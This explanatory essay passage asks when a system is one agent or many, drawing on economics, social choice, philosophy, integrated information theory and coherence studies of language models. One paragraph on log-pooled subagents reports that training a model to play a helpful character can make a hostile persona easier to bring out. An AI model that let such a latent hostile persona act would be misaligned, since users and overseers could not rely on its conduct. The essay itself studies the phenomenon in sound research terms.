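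Kalai and colleagues showed that *n* − 1 orderings are enough to explain any choices among *n* dishes. There is at least one dish, say pie, that she doesn't choose from the full menu. For each of the other *n* − 1 dishes, there is an ordering that puts that dish first and pie second. Whenever she chooses a dish other than pie, that dish's ordering explains the choice. Whenever she chooses pie, some other dish must be missing from the menu, and in the missing dish's ordering pie is the best of what remains.

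Ten dishes make 1,013 menus of at least two dishes. Nine orderings of the dishes can explain any set of choices from those menus, even if the choices were made at random.

### Couples with one budget

Two agents can also make each choice together instead of taking turns, as a couple might when deciding what to buy. In the 1980s, the economist Pierre-André Chiappori proposed a model of how couples do this. In this model, each partner has stable preferences, but their bargaining power can change from week to week. Their decisions are efficient, which means that no other affordable purchase would have made one partner better off without making the other worse off.

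This model is harder to refute than the two-selves model, and impossible to refute when there are only two goods. If one partner cares only about apples and the other only about bananas, every way of spending the whole budget is efficient, including the three purchases that ruled out the two-selves model. So the same choices can rule out two agents who alternate and still fit two agents who bargain.

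Three goods are enough for a real test. Laurens Cherchye, Bram De Rock and Frederic Vermeulen developed general tests of this kind in 2007. For example, suppose a couple buys apples, bananas and cherries for three weeks. Each week a different fruit costs €4 a kilo and the other two cost €1. The couple always buys 5 kilos of the expensive fruit and 1 kilo of each of the others, for €22. At any week's prices, the baskets from the other two weeks would together have cost €20.

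If the couple spends efficiently, each week must be strictly better than the other two for at least one partner. Otherwise, each partner would have done at least as well in some other week, and the couple could have given each of them what he or she ate in that other week and still had money left. But there are three weeks and only two partners, so two of the weeks, say one and three, would have to be best for the same partner. That partner would be better off in week one than in week three and also better off in week three than in week one, which is impossible. So no two people with stable tastes could have made these purchases efficiently.

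Using Canadian data, Martin Browning and Chiappori found in 1998 that single people's spending was consistent with one set of preferences. Couples' spending was not, but it did fit a model of two people who decide efficiently. This is about as strong as evidence for two agents can be from choices alone, because the one-agent model failed only for the households with two people, and the two-agent model passed a test it could have failed.

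### What extra agents should cost

Adding agents to a model never worsens its fit to the choices, so a fair comparison has to penalize the model for each extra set of preferences and for specifying whose preferences are in control at each moment. The second penalty is easy to forget and is often much larger than the first.

We can measure the size of a description of the diner's choices by counting the bits needed to write them all down, as with Dennett's pictures of black bars. An ordering of ten dishes takes about 22 bits. If nothing predicts which of two orderings she will use, recording which one she used takes up to one more bit for every menu.

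| Description of the diner's choices from 1,013 menus | Approximate bits |
|---|---|
| One ordering, no mistakes | 22 |
| Two orderings, with a simple rule for whose turn it is | 44, plus the rule |
| One ordering, with mistakes on 10% of menus | 690 |
| Two orderings, with no rule for whose turn it is | Up to 1,060 |
| A plain list of every choice | 2,290 |
| Nine orderings, with no rule for whose turn it is | Up to 3,410 |

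A diner's choices may not fit one ordering, or even two. But the nine-ordering model is longer than a plain list of her choices, so it explains nothing. Two orderings without a rule are justified only if a single ordering gets more than about 18% of her choices wrong. Below that, it is simpler to describe her as one agent who makes mistakes.

A two-agent model is much more useful when it includes a rule for which agent chooses when. If one ordering governs lunch and the other dinner, the second agent adds almost no complexity, and the model also predicts tomorrow's dinner. The smoker's evening and morning selves follow a rule like this, which is why the two-agent model of him is tempting. Without a rule, an observer can divide the past choices between two selves but can't predict which one will choose next.

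Another way to penalize flexibility, which Chen and colleagues use, is to subtract the score that random choices would get on the same budgets. The two-self model fits any two fruit purchases, so it scores perfectly for both the real shopper and a random one, and the difference is zero. The one-agent model scores 0.8 for the real shopper and 0.98 for a random one, a difference of −0.18. The purchases therefore support neither model, and it makes sense to observe the man for longer.

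### Committees with vetoes

The fruit shopper has too many preferences, but other systems seem to have too few. Suppose a man won't swap his pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, and wouldn't swap the mushroom pizza for pepperoni if he had that instead. His preferences are incomplete, which means that for some pairs of options he neither prefers one to the other nor considers them equally good. If he considered the two pizzas equally good, he would swap for a small bribe, but he refuses even then.

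*Why Subagents?* models such a man as a committee in which every member has a veto. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. Both accept a change from plain cheese to either topping, or from one topping to both. But the pepperoni member blocks any swap from pepperoni to mushrooms, and the mushroom member blocks the reverse. Each member has an ordinary utility function, although the committee as a whole doesn't.

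A committee like this can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as they contain no cycles. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences, and here it is two. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a related result for gambles. If someone's preferences leave some pairs of gambles unranked but otherwise obey the usual axioms, there is a set of utility functions such that he weakly prefers one gamble to another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility.

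The veto model rules out more behaviour than turn-taking does. Every change has to leave all the members at least as well off, so the committee can never pay for a series of trades that returns it to where it started. The model also explains why a system's choices can depend on its past. According to *Why Subagents?*, a financial market has no overall utility function because what it will accept depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which depends on earlier trades. But fitting the model doesn't show that a system has separate parts, because a man with a strong habit of keeping whatever he has would turn down the same pizzas.

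John Wentworth, who wrote that essay in 2019, was later persuaded that its main point was wrong. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he co-wrote, argues that a committee like this has a reason to turn itself into a single agent. In its example, John and David share a pizza and get the following value from each topping:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |

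John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. They could do better by signing a contract in which each gives up his veto. Suppose that over a hundred evenings the contract changes ten mushroom pizzas to anchovy and ten anchovy pizzas to pepperoni. They end up with as much anchovy as before, ten fewer mushroom pizzas and ten more pepperoni, so each of them gains ten points. If the offers don't balance, they can use a lottery to decide whether to drop each veto. With both vetoes gone, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, as a single agent might.

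The argument needs several assumptions, many of which *Why Not Subagents?* lists. John and David must expect the same offers, their bargaining must not break down, and they must be able to keep their promises. A commenter on the paper adds that it considers only one way to act on incomplete preferences, a short-sighted rule that compares each offer with the pizza in hand. An agent that also remembered what it had turned down, or planned ahead, might avoid the losses while its preferences stayed incomplete. The argument therefore shows that parts with the same desires can look like one agent or like two, depending on whether they can make binding agreements, but it doesn't show that every committee will merge.

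### Does everything maximise something?

A sceptic might say that this testing is pointless because any behaviour maximises *some* utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the system actually does and 0 to everything else. By this standard the fruit shopper is perfectly coherent, because he wanted 4 kilos of bananas in the first week and 4 kilos of apples in the second, and he got both.

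The sceptic is right, but a utility function written after the event is as useless for prediction as the beliefs of Dennett's lectern. Economists get predictions by restricting the function in advance. In Afriat's test, utility depends only on what is in the basket, not on the date. The function must also stay the same from one purchase to the next and rank bigger baskets higher. Without that last restriction, someone who liked all baskets equally would fit every possible list of purchases. Under these restrictions, none of the 25,000 random choosers in the Dutch simulation passed.

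The restrictions also make the result depend on how the observer describes the options. If the fruit shopper judges quality by price, he fails the test when we assume utility depends only on kilos, but he could pass if we let it depend on price too. We would need other evidence to decide which description is right, such as whether he still buys the more expensive fruit after tasting both. Without such evidence, adding price to the utility function just to make him pass would be unjustified.

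A perfect score of 1 doesn't show that someone is choosing sensibly. Choi and colleagues note that their test puts no limit on what a person maximises. A participant who always put every point in the red account would score 1, even in rounds where blue points were much cheaper. Since either account was equally likely to pay out, choosing only blue in those rounds would have given her the same chance of a larger payment.

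To catch this, they added a mirror image of each choice, with the two accounts swapped, and scored the combined list. Suppose her budget would buy 100 blue points or 50 red ones, and she takes the 50 red. In the mirror image, she takes 50 blue points when she could have had 100 red. In each case, the allocation she chose in the other case would have cost half as much, so her score on the pair falls from 1 to 0.5. The participants' average fell from 0.881 to 0.733. A one-agent model therefore fits people noticeably less well when it requires sensible goals than when it allows any goals.

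### Coherence in language models

Researchers have recently made similar measurements of AI language models, and the two best-known results seem to point in opposite directions.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked about each pair several times, with the options in both orders, and combined the answers. They then fitted a utility function with some randomness in it. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

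P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ, the standard normal distribution function, turns a gap of zero into a probability of one half and a large positive gap into a probability close to one.

The function fitted the larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent values emerge as models grow. The models' other behaviour matched these values less closely. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their own highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time.

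Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at mistakes instead of preferences. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the total error into two parts. Bias is the part that comes from being wrong in the same way every time, and variance is the part that comes from being wrong in different ways. Their measure is

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

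A clock that is always ten minutes fast scores 0, and one that is ten minutes fast half the time and ten minutes slow the other half scores 1.

The models' errors were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned for longer. When Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, the longer attempts were also more incoherent, though about equally accurate, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern. In one family of models, the larger ones made more coherent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy.

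Some of the apparent conflict arises because the second measure, error-incoherence, is a ratio. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and a larger model has a value of 1 for both. Error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.5, even though the larger model is more accurate and its answers vary less.

The studies also treat randomness differently. Mazeika and colleagues average over repeated answers before they look for cycles, and averaging removes variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from one model, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. So a model can have consistent preferences on average and still be erratic in any single attempt at a long task.

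Neither measure implies the other. A model that always preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would have incoherent preferences, but it would give the same answers every time and so show no variance. Together, the results suggest that these models, all from 2025 or earlier, were partially coherent. One set of goals described their averaged answers to short questions well, but it would have been much worse at predicting how they would go wrong on a long piece of work.

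## How separate parts combine into one agent, and when they fail to

A system can be incoherent even if every part is perfectly coherent. Legal scholars noticed this in the 1980s in courts with several judges. Suppose three judges have to decide whether a builder owes a customer damages. Under the law, he does if and only if the two had a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he break its terms? | Does he owe damages? |
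|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not, because the court accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If we modeled the court as an agent with the beliefs in the bottom row, we couldn't predict what it would do next, since its premises imply that it should make the builder pay and its conclusion implies that it should let him off.

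### List and Pettit's theorem

A different voting rule won't solve the problem. List and Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved in 2002 that no rule for turning members' judgments into group judgments can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of views that consistent members might hold.
- It treats all members alike, so if two of them swapped opinions, the result would be the same.
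- It treats all propositions alike. Whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on which members accept it, and the same pattern of votes has the same effect whatever the proposition is.
- The group ends up with a complete and consistent set of judgments.

The theorem applies whenever the group has to judge two separate propositions and whether both are true. For three judges, the proof is short. The rule treats all judges alike and all propositions alike, so its verdict on each proposition can depend only on the number of votes. In the table, two judges think there was a valid contract and one thinks there wasn't, and the court has to decide one way or the other. If two votes beat one, the court reaches the inconsistent bottom row. If one vote beats two, the court finds that there was no contract and no breach, but that the builder owes damages anyway, because one judge thinks so.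 That is also inconsistent, and there are no other possibilities.

In a sequel with the same main title, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) compared the theorem with older results about preferences. The best known is by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no voting rule can satisfy a few mild conditions and still turn every set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking. For example, suppose one friend ranks pizza above curry above sushi, another ranks curry above sushi above pizza, and a third ranks sushi above pizza above curry. A majority prefers pizza to curry, a majority prefers curry to sushi, and a majority prefers sushi to pizza, so the group would fail a test for a single preference ordering that each friend would pass.

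### What each way out costs

Real courts and committees do reach consistent decisions, so they must give up at least one of the conditions. One option is premise-based voting, in which the judges vote only on the contract and the breach, then derive the verdict. The builder has to pay, although two of the three judges think he shouldn't. This method doesn't treat all propositions alike, so somebody has to decide which ones count as premises. It also rewards tactical voting. Judge B, who thinks the builder owes nothing, can get that verdict by pretending to think the contract was invalid.

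Another option is to vote on the issues in sequence. Once earlier decisions settle an issue, the court doesn't vote on it. The result then depends on the order:

| Order of the issues | What the court ends up holding |
|---|---|
| Contract, breach, damages | Valid contract, broken, so he owes damages |
| Damages, contract, breach | He owes nothing, the contract was valid, so he didn't break it |
| Damages, breach, contract | He owes nothing, he broke the terms, so the contract wasn't valid |

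Each row is consistent, but each contains one judgment that two of the three judges reject. Whoever sets the agenda can choose among the three rulings. Even an observer who knew every judge's opinion couldn't predict the court's beliefs without knowing the order in which it formed them.

The court could also require unanimity. It would then never contradict itself, but in this case it would have no opinion about anything. Or one judge could decide everything, which would make the group as coherent as that judge but give the other two no influence.

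Sometimes the members' opinions fit together well enough for majority voting to produce consistent group views. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) gives a condition that guarantees this. It must be possible to line up the members so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side and everyone who rejects it is on the other. If the number of members is odd, the person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group adopts that person's views, which are consistent. Suppose Judge C thought there was no contract *and* no breach. The judges could stand in the order A, B, C, and the court would agree with B on everything. With the original Judge C, no order meets the condition. The condition depends on what the members happen to think, so a group can't secure it by choosing a better voting rule.

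The dilemma also depends on the court having to answer yes or no. If it averaged the judges' opinions instead, it would give a probability of two thirds to a valid contract, two thirds to a breach and one third to both. These probabilities are coherent, and they match the beliefs of someone who thinks each judge is equally likely to be right. The contradiction appears only when the court rounds them to yes or no, which it must do to decide whether to order the builder to pay.

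### Coherent components with incoherent forecasts

Averaging requires every member to have an opinion on every question. Many systems divide the questions among their parts to save time and effort, and then even probabilities can conflict. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, studied this in AI systems that pass different questions to different language models. Suppose one model gives the Republican candidate a 60% chance of winning an election, another gives the Democrat 60%, and one of the two must win. Each model is consistent on its own, but a system that accepts both numbers would pay 60 cents for a bet on each candidate that returns $1 if that candidate wins, spending $1.20 to get back $1.

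Kotawala measures the incoherence by the distance from the system's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones:

*ε*\* = √[(*p*₁ − *q*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *q*₂)² + …]

Here the *p*s are the system's probabilities and the *q*s are the closest set that obeys the laws of probability. In the election, the closest set is 50% and 50%, so *ε*\* is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. In a worse case, four models each estimated the chance that a different sector would produce the largest American AI flotation of 2026. The four sectors covered every possibility, but the probabilities added up to 2.5 instead of 1, and *ε*\* was about 0.75.

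If just one component answers each question, coherent components guarantee a coherent system only when no logical constraint connects one component's questions to another's. Kotawala proved that any such constraint, beyond those the components already respect separately, makes a conflict possible. The court faces the same problem when it votes on each proposition separately, because the law connects the verdict to the other two votes.

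To see how often conflicts happen in practice, Kotawala used 1,876 combinations of forecasts from four mid-sized language models. Each combination covered a small group of logically related questions. Kotawala adjusted each model's answers so that they were coherent across the group, then picked a model at random for each question and kept only its answer. Any incoherence therefore came from mixing the models.

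| How the questions are related | Share of combinations that were incoherent |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of several outcomes will happen | 94% |
| One question is the opposite of the other | 66% |
| A third question asks whether at least one of two events will happen | 43% |
| A third question asks whether both of two events will happen | 33% |

Disagreement between different models caused only part of the incoherence. When Kotawala replaced the four models with four runs of a single model, between 22% and 60% of the average incoherence remained, depending on the type of question. Stronger models reduced the size of the incoherence but not its frequency. On lists of rival outcomes, a panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 gave incoherent answers 98% of the time, but the average *ε*\* fell from 0.118 to 0.072.

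Kotawala also tried several remedies. For 20 lists of rival outcomes, Kotawala showed each model the full list, the rule that the probabilities must add up to one, and the other models' answers. This cut the average *ε*\* from 0.519 to 0.298, but all 20 lists stayed incoherent. A more capable planning model that could keep consulting the specialists removed the incoherence in all 200 trials, but it needed nearly seven calls per question. The fastest remedy was to replace the answers with the nearest coherent set, which takes about a millisecond. The components don't have to communicate for this, but someone has to write down the constraints in advance. That was easy here because the experiments were mostly simulations built from questions with known logical relations. It would be much harder for a system whose parts exchange ordinary prose.

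A system can become coherent through a lot of communication between its parts, or through a simple correction that replaces their forecasts with the nearest coherent ones. After the correction, the system bets as one agent would, even though its parts still disagree. The corrected forecasts may still be inaccurate.

### Whether a group agent breaks up its members

A court that uses premise-based voting can hold the builder liable even when most of its judges think he isn't. List and Pettit take this gap between a group's judgments and its members' as a reason to treat the group as an agent in its own right. In *Group Agency* (2011), they argue that some groups really are agents, and that the people in them remain agents too. On this view, Judge B and the court are separate agents who disagree about whether the builder is liable.

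Rovane thinks this combination is unstable. On her view, an agent is committed to overall rational unity, but achieving it always takes effort, and nobody has it just by being a human being. If the judges put this effort into making the court's decisions consistent, the thoughts they have on the court's behalf belong to the court's point of view and are no longer available to unify the judges' separate lives. Judge B might spend the day reasoning from precedents she thinks are mistaken, then go home and plan an unrelated holiday. In Rovane's terms, part of Judge B's life belongs to the group, and what remains is an agent smaller than a human being.

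She allows that people can make some collective decisions while remaining intact as separate agents. She gives the example of citizens settling common principles in the political communities that Rousseau and Rawls imagined. She doesn't count these communities as group agents in the full sense.

An ordinary court seems to fit List and Pettit's description better than Rovane's. Judge B knows that she disagrees with the court, can write a dissent, and can weigh her job against her holiday when they clash. One set of beliefs and goals still predicts most of what she does, including how she votes. Rovane's description becomes more plausible as the group takes over more of its members' reasoning. If an employee applied her company's priorities at work without ever asking how they fitted with her own, a model of her as one agent would predict her behaviour poorly whenever the two conflicted.

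### Roelofs's hyper-married couple

In *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge*, the philosopher Luke Roelofs asks what would happen if a group completely took over its members' reasoning. In the paper's example, Alfie and Bettie live about a hundred years from now and decide to become "hyper-married". Implants connect their brains, so each can revise the other's thoughts and move the other's body. They share all their evidence and all their reasons for acting, and each thinks only about what "we" should do.

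Suppose Bettie concludes that they don't need bread. Alfie's reasoning immediately corrects this conclusion, and she concludes that they do. Since Alfie's body is closer to the shop, her new conclusion acts directly on his brain and he walks to the bread aisle. Someone could also describe this as a single agent, the couple, changing its mind and sending one of its two bodies for bread. Roelofs accepts that both descriptions are of the same events. Unlike List and Pettit, he doesn't try to show that the couple's agency is something over and above its members'.

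On Rovane's view, Alfie and Bettie now share one rational point of view, so they are one agent with two bodies. Roelofs replies that a point of view can contain smaller points of view, because the connections that make it up come in degrees. Signals within a brain would probably be faster and more reliable than signals through an implant, so Alfie's thoughts would be more closely connected to one another than to Bettie's. If Alfie also cared more about speed and Bettie more about certainty, he would often jump to a wrong conclusion and she would take a while to correct it. They might even struggle briefly over which way to move the same body.

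One objection is that we don't normally count an agent inside a larger agent, just as we don't call the left half of a rock "a rock", although it would be one if it broke off. Roelofs thinks this is only a habit of speech. The left half has everything a rock needs except a gap between it and the right half, and even when Alfie's brain is linked to Bettie's, he can still do what agents do.

Rovane's better reply is that we need the concept of an agent to deal with one another. Nobody can persuade Alfie or make him a promise without involving Bettie, because she hears everything he hears and helps form his answer. Roelofs grants this but points out that we also use the concept to explain behaviour. For explanation, the two-agent model is worth its extra complexity, because it predicts that the couple's hasty mistakes will start in Alfie's brain and the corrections in Bettie's. In a one-agent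 model, both would be noise. For dealings such as a sale, a shopkeeper can still reasonably treat them as one customer.

Roelofs concedes that his argument is weaker if the members' thoughts don't form clusters. If the implants worked as well as the brain's own connections and the two brains had no characteristic differences, there would be little reason to pick out Alfie as a separate agent. He also concludes that ordinary people can't rule out agents inside them just because they aren't aware of any, since Alfie and Bettie aren't aware of themselves as separate agents either, though this doesn't show that such agents exist.

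### When every member gains

Members that survive inside a group may still be worse off there. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Su Hyeong Lee, Risi Kondor and Richard Ngo work out when joining benefits every member. They represent an agent as a list of probabilities for possible outcomes. A high probability means that the agent expects the outcome and tends to bring it about, so a hungry agent gives a high probability to eating. The agent's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that happens, which is 0 if it was certain, about −0.7 if it gave even odds, and about −9.2 if it gave one chance in ten thousand.

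They compare two ways to combine agents, where each agent *i* has a weight βᵢ and the weights add up to one:

Linear pool: P(*o*) = β₁P₁(*o*) + β₂P₂(*o*) + …

Logarithmic pool: P(*o*) = P₁(*o*)^β₁ × P₂(*o*)^β₂ × … / *Z*

The number *Z* rescales the second list so that it adds up to one. A linear pool works like drawing lots to decide who chooses. A logarithmic pool gives each member something close to a veto, because one tiny probability makes the whole product small. Unlike in the pizza committee, a member can make an outcome unlikely without blocking it altogether.

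A member gains if its expected score is higher under the pool's probabilities than under its own. With a linear pool, no member can gain without another losing. Such a pool is equivalent to drawing one member at random, with chances given by the pool's weights, and using that member's probabilities. If the draw picks Ann, outcomes follow her probabilities, and nobody's list can have a higher expected logarithmic score than hers. The members' average score is then at most what Ann would have got alone, and it is lower if anyone differs from her. The same holds for every other member. Averaged over all the draws, the group therefore does worse than its members did separately if any of them differ, so at least one member must lose.

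Logarithmic pooling also fails if there are only two outcomes. Suppose Ann gives dinner a probability of 0.6 and Ben gives it 0.8, and the only alternative is a film. Both would score better if dinner were more likely, but with equal weights the pool gives it about 0.71, so Ann gains and Ben loses. If they had leaned in opposite directions, both would have lost, because the pooled probability always lies between theirs and would have made each person's favourite less likely.

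A third outcome gives them something to agree on. Suppose Ann likes opera and can't stand boxing, Ben is the reverse, and both like dinner even more:

| | Opera | Boxing | Dinner | Expected score for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann alone | 0.4 | 0.0001 | 0.5999 | −0.674 |
| Ben alone | 0.0001 | 0.4 | 0.5999 | −0.674 |
| Linear pool | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.600 | −2.33 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.979 | −0.605 |

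The logarithmic pool with equal weights multiplies the two probabilities for each outcome, takes the square root, and rescales. Before rescaling, opera gets √(0.4 × 0.0001), or about 0.006, and dinner gets 0.5999. After rescaling, dinner is nearly certain. Ann loses almost all her chance of opera, but the near-certainty of dinner leaves both of them better off. The linear pool is much worse because Ann ends up at the boxing one evening in five.

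Having three outcomes doesn't always let both agents gain. If Ann's probabilities were 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and Ben's were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, dinner would be neither one's favourite, and combining would lower each one's expected score from about −0.90 to −1.33. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that for some sets of agents, no choice of weights lets every agent gain. They also prove that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. For example, a new job might be good for a woman overall but bad for the part of her that wants to sleep.

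The gains in these examples depend on treating agents as having fixed tendencies. Ann could score −0.511 without Ben's help by choosing dinner every time, but the theory defines her by her list of probabilities, so she goes to the opera on 40% of evenings. An agent that always chose its highest-scoring outcome could never gain from pooling, since it would already have the best score available. So the theorem describes how fixed tendencies can reinforce one another, but it is less convincing as an account of why a planner would join a group.

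Fixed tendencies may be a reasonable description of neural networks. Most language models add up a score for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and then convert the totals into probabilities. If several parts of the network contribute to those totals, the result is a logarithmic pool. Lee, Kondor and Ngo use this to explain why training a model to play a helpful character sometimes makes a hostile one easier to bring out. If the helpful character gains weight and the model's overall behaviour barely changes, another change must offset this. A hostile character could have gained weight, but another helpful character could have lost it instead. The argument doesn't apply if training changes the model's behaviour a lot, as it is usually meant to do.

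### Why a decomposition isn't evidence of parts

The same mathematics works backwards, which is why anyone can split an agent into as many subagents as they like, provided that it gives every outcome some probability. With two equally weighted subagents, the recipe is simple. Choose almost any list of probabilities Q for the first, and give the second

P₂(*o*) ∝ P(*o*)² / Q(*o*)

where P is the original agent and ∝ means "after rescaling to add up to one". Multiplying the two lists and taking square roots cancels Q, so P comes back exactly.

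Suppose a dog chooses between sleeping, eating and playing. Here are two ways to divide it:

| | Sleep | Eat | Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole dog | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| First division: a playful subagent | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| First division: its partner | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Second division: a greedy subagent | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Second division: its partner | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

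Both pairs reproduce the dog's behaviour perfectly, because in each pair the partner was chosen only to make the sum correct. The same method gives ten subagents if we choose nine and calculate the tenth. Someone who has never seen the dog can even pick some of the subagents first, as long as there are enough others to compensate for them.

Requiring every subagent to gain from the arrangement rules out many ways of dividing an agent, including any that split it into slightly altered copies of itself. But this requirement can never single out one set of parts as the real subagents. Small changes to the subagents make only small changes to their gains, so if one division passes, others that differ from it very slightly also pass. Lee, Kondor and Ngo accept that their subagents needn't correspond to anything a researcher could identify inside a trained network.

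We have to interfere with a system to find out which parts it really has. If an injury stopped the dog from playing but didn't affect its sleeping or eating, that would be some evidence that play has a separate mechanism. With Alfie and Bettie, we could switch off the implants and see whether each could still go out and buy bread.

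## How much causal connection one agent needs

If we switched off the implants that connect Alfie and Bettie, we would learn something about their wiring that we couldn't learn by watching them shop. Two pairs of lamps show why. Every second, each lamp in the self-copying pair copies its own last state, and each lamp in the swapping pair copies its partner's. If all four lamps are on, they all stay on, so we can't tell the pairs apart without switching a lamp off. In the self-copying pair, that lamp stays off. In the swapping pair, it comes back on a second later and its partner goes off.

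Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, proves the same point for units that sometimes make copying errors. When all the units are on, each possible next state has the same probability under both kinds of wiring.

### Parts that are nearly separate

In most systems, the parts affect each other a little. Herbert Simon called many of these systems nearly decomposable in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), meaning that the connections within each part are strong and the connections between parts are weak but not negligible.

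Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each. The temperature difference between cubicles in the same room halves every half hour, and the difference between the rooms halves every day.

| | Room A, first cubicle | Room A, second cubicle | Room B, first cubicle | Room B, second cubicle |
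|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 °C | 20 °C | 16 °C | 10 °C |
| After four hours | 24 °C | 24 °C | 14 °C | 14 °C |
| After five days | 19 °C | 19 °C | 19 °C | 19 °C |

Someone who did not know about room B would predict that room A settles at 25 °C. That prediction is off by less than a degree after four hours, but by six degrees after five days. To correct it, they would only need to know room B's average temperature. Room A would have ended up the same if both of room B's cubicles had started at 13 °C. Simon showed that, in general, the parts of such a system are roughly independent in the short run, and in the long run each part depends only on totals or averages of the others.

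Simon finds the same structure in companies, where people deal mostly with their own department. We could predict what a factory will do this afternoon without knowing anything about the sales office. To predict what it will do over a year, we would need to know how much the sales office sold, but not who sold it. So the best number of agents in a model may depend on how far ahead we want to predict.

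Heat flow is an unusually simple example because a weak connection always has a weak effect. *Simon on complexity* (2013) objects that in many other systems a small difference can grow into a large one, which makes it hard to separate one part's influence from another's. A fire alarm, for example, may do nothing for years and then empty a building. A thin connection can therefore matter a great deal, which is one reason a split-brain patient who still has about 1 cm of corpus callosum is interesting.

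### Measuring what a cut destroys

One way to measure integration is to ask how much information a system loses when someone cuts it in two. *Integrated Information and Metastability in Systems of Coupled Oscillators* (2016) compares how well the whole system predicts its future, or reconstructs its past, with how well its two halves do so separately:

integration = information the whole has about its own past − information each part has about its own past, added together

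Two lamps have four possible states. If all four were equally likely a second ago, learning which one occurred gives 2 bits of information. In the swapping pair, if the left lamp is now on and the right one off, then a second ago the left one was off and the right one on. The pair's present state therefore reveals its whole past. But the left lamp's present state reveals only the right lamp's earlier state, and vice versa, so after the cut neither lamp's state gives any information about its own past.

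| Wiring | The whole | The parts, added together | Lost in the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lamp copies itself | 2 bits | 1 + 1 bits | 0 bits |
| Each lamp copies the other | 2 bits | 0 + 0 bits | 2 bits |

In a bigger system, the amount of information lost depends on where we cut. Suppose we add a third lamp to the swapping pair, and this lamp just copies its own previous state. Cutting between the two swapping lamps loses 2 bits, but cutting off the new lamp loses nothing. The usual rule is to take the cut that loses the least, so the three lamps together score 0. *System Integrated Information* (2022) calls this cut the system's fault line.

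This toy measure can give odd results, including negative values. If two self-copying lamps always start in the same state, their joint present state gives only 1 bit of information about their joint past. Each lamp also gives 1 bit about its own past, so the integration is 1 − 2 = −1 bit. *Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity* (2021) explains that such measures become negative when the parts mostly duplicate one another's information.

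The toy measure is a simplified relative of integrated information, the central quantity in a theory of consciousness proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. It is close to an early version, for which *On a Model for Integrated Information* (2010) proves that independent parts always score zero. The current formula is different. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) added the requirement that a system's score can't be higher than its differentiation, which measures how uncertain its state was. For two swapping units that are both on, and that each copy correctly with probability η, Tanabe derives

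score = min[2η² log₂(2η), −2 log₂ η]

As copying becomes perfect, the first term, which measures the damage done by the cut, rises to 2, and the second, which measures uncertainty, falls to 0. So a perfect swapping pair scores 0 on the current measure, compared with 2 bits on the toy measure. Its score peaks at about 0.75, when each unit copies correctly about 77% of the time. The self-copying pair scores 0 at every level of reliability.

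The theory also corrects for the size of the cut. Cutting one element off from a large network usually does little damage, so the least damaging cut would often separate just one element. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) therefore uses the cut that does the least damage relative to the most it could have done. If a few elements connect two large clusters, this cut falls between the clusters.

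### Integrated information theory's exclusion rule

Any set of elements is a candidate conscious subject, and a brain contains an enormous number of overlapping sets. Fekete, van Leeuwen and Edelman (2016) call this the boundary problem in *System, Subsystem, Hive*. A measure that classifies a person as conscious will probably also classify large parts of her brain, her brain plus some irrelevant object, and groups of people as conscious.

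Integrated information theory avoids this with its exclusion rule. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) states that a set of elements counts only if it scores higher than every other set that shares an element with it.

Suppose three lamps form a ring in which each copies the one before. On the toy measure, cutting off any lamp loses 2 bits. Any two lamps without the third score only 1 bit, because only one copies the other. The ring therefore counts, rather than any pair within it. A separate ring in another room would also count, since the two rings share no lamps.

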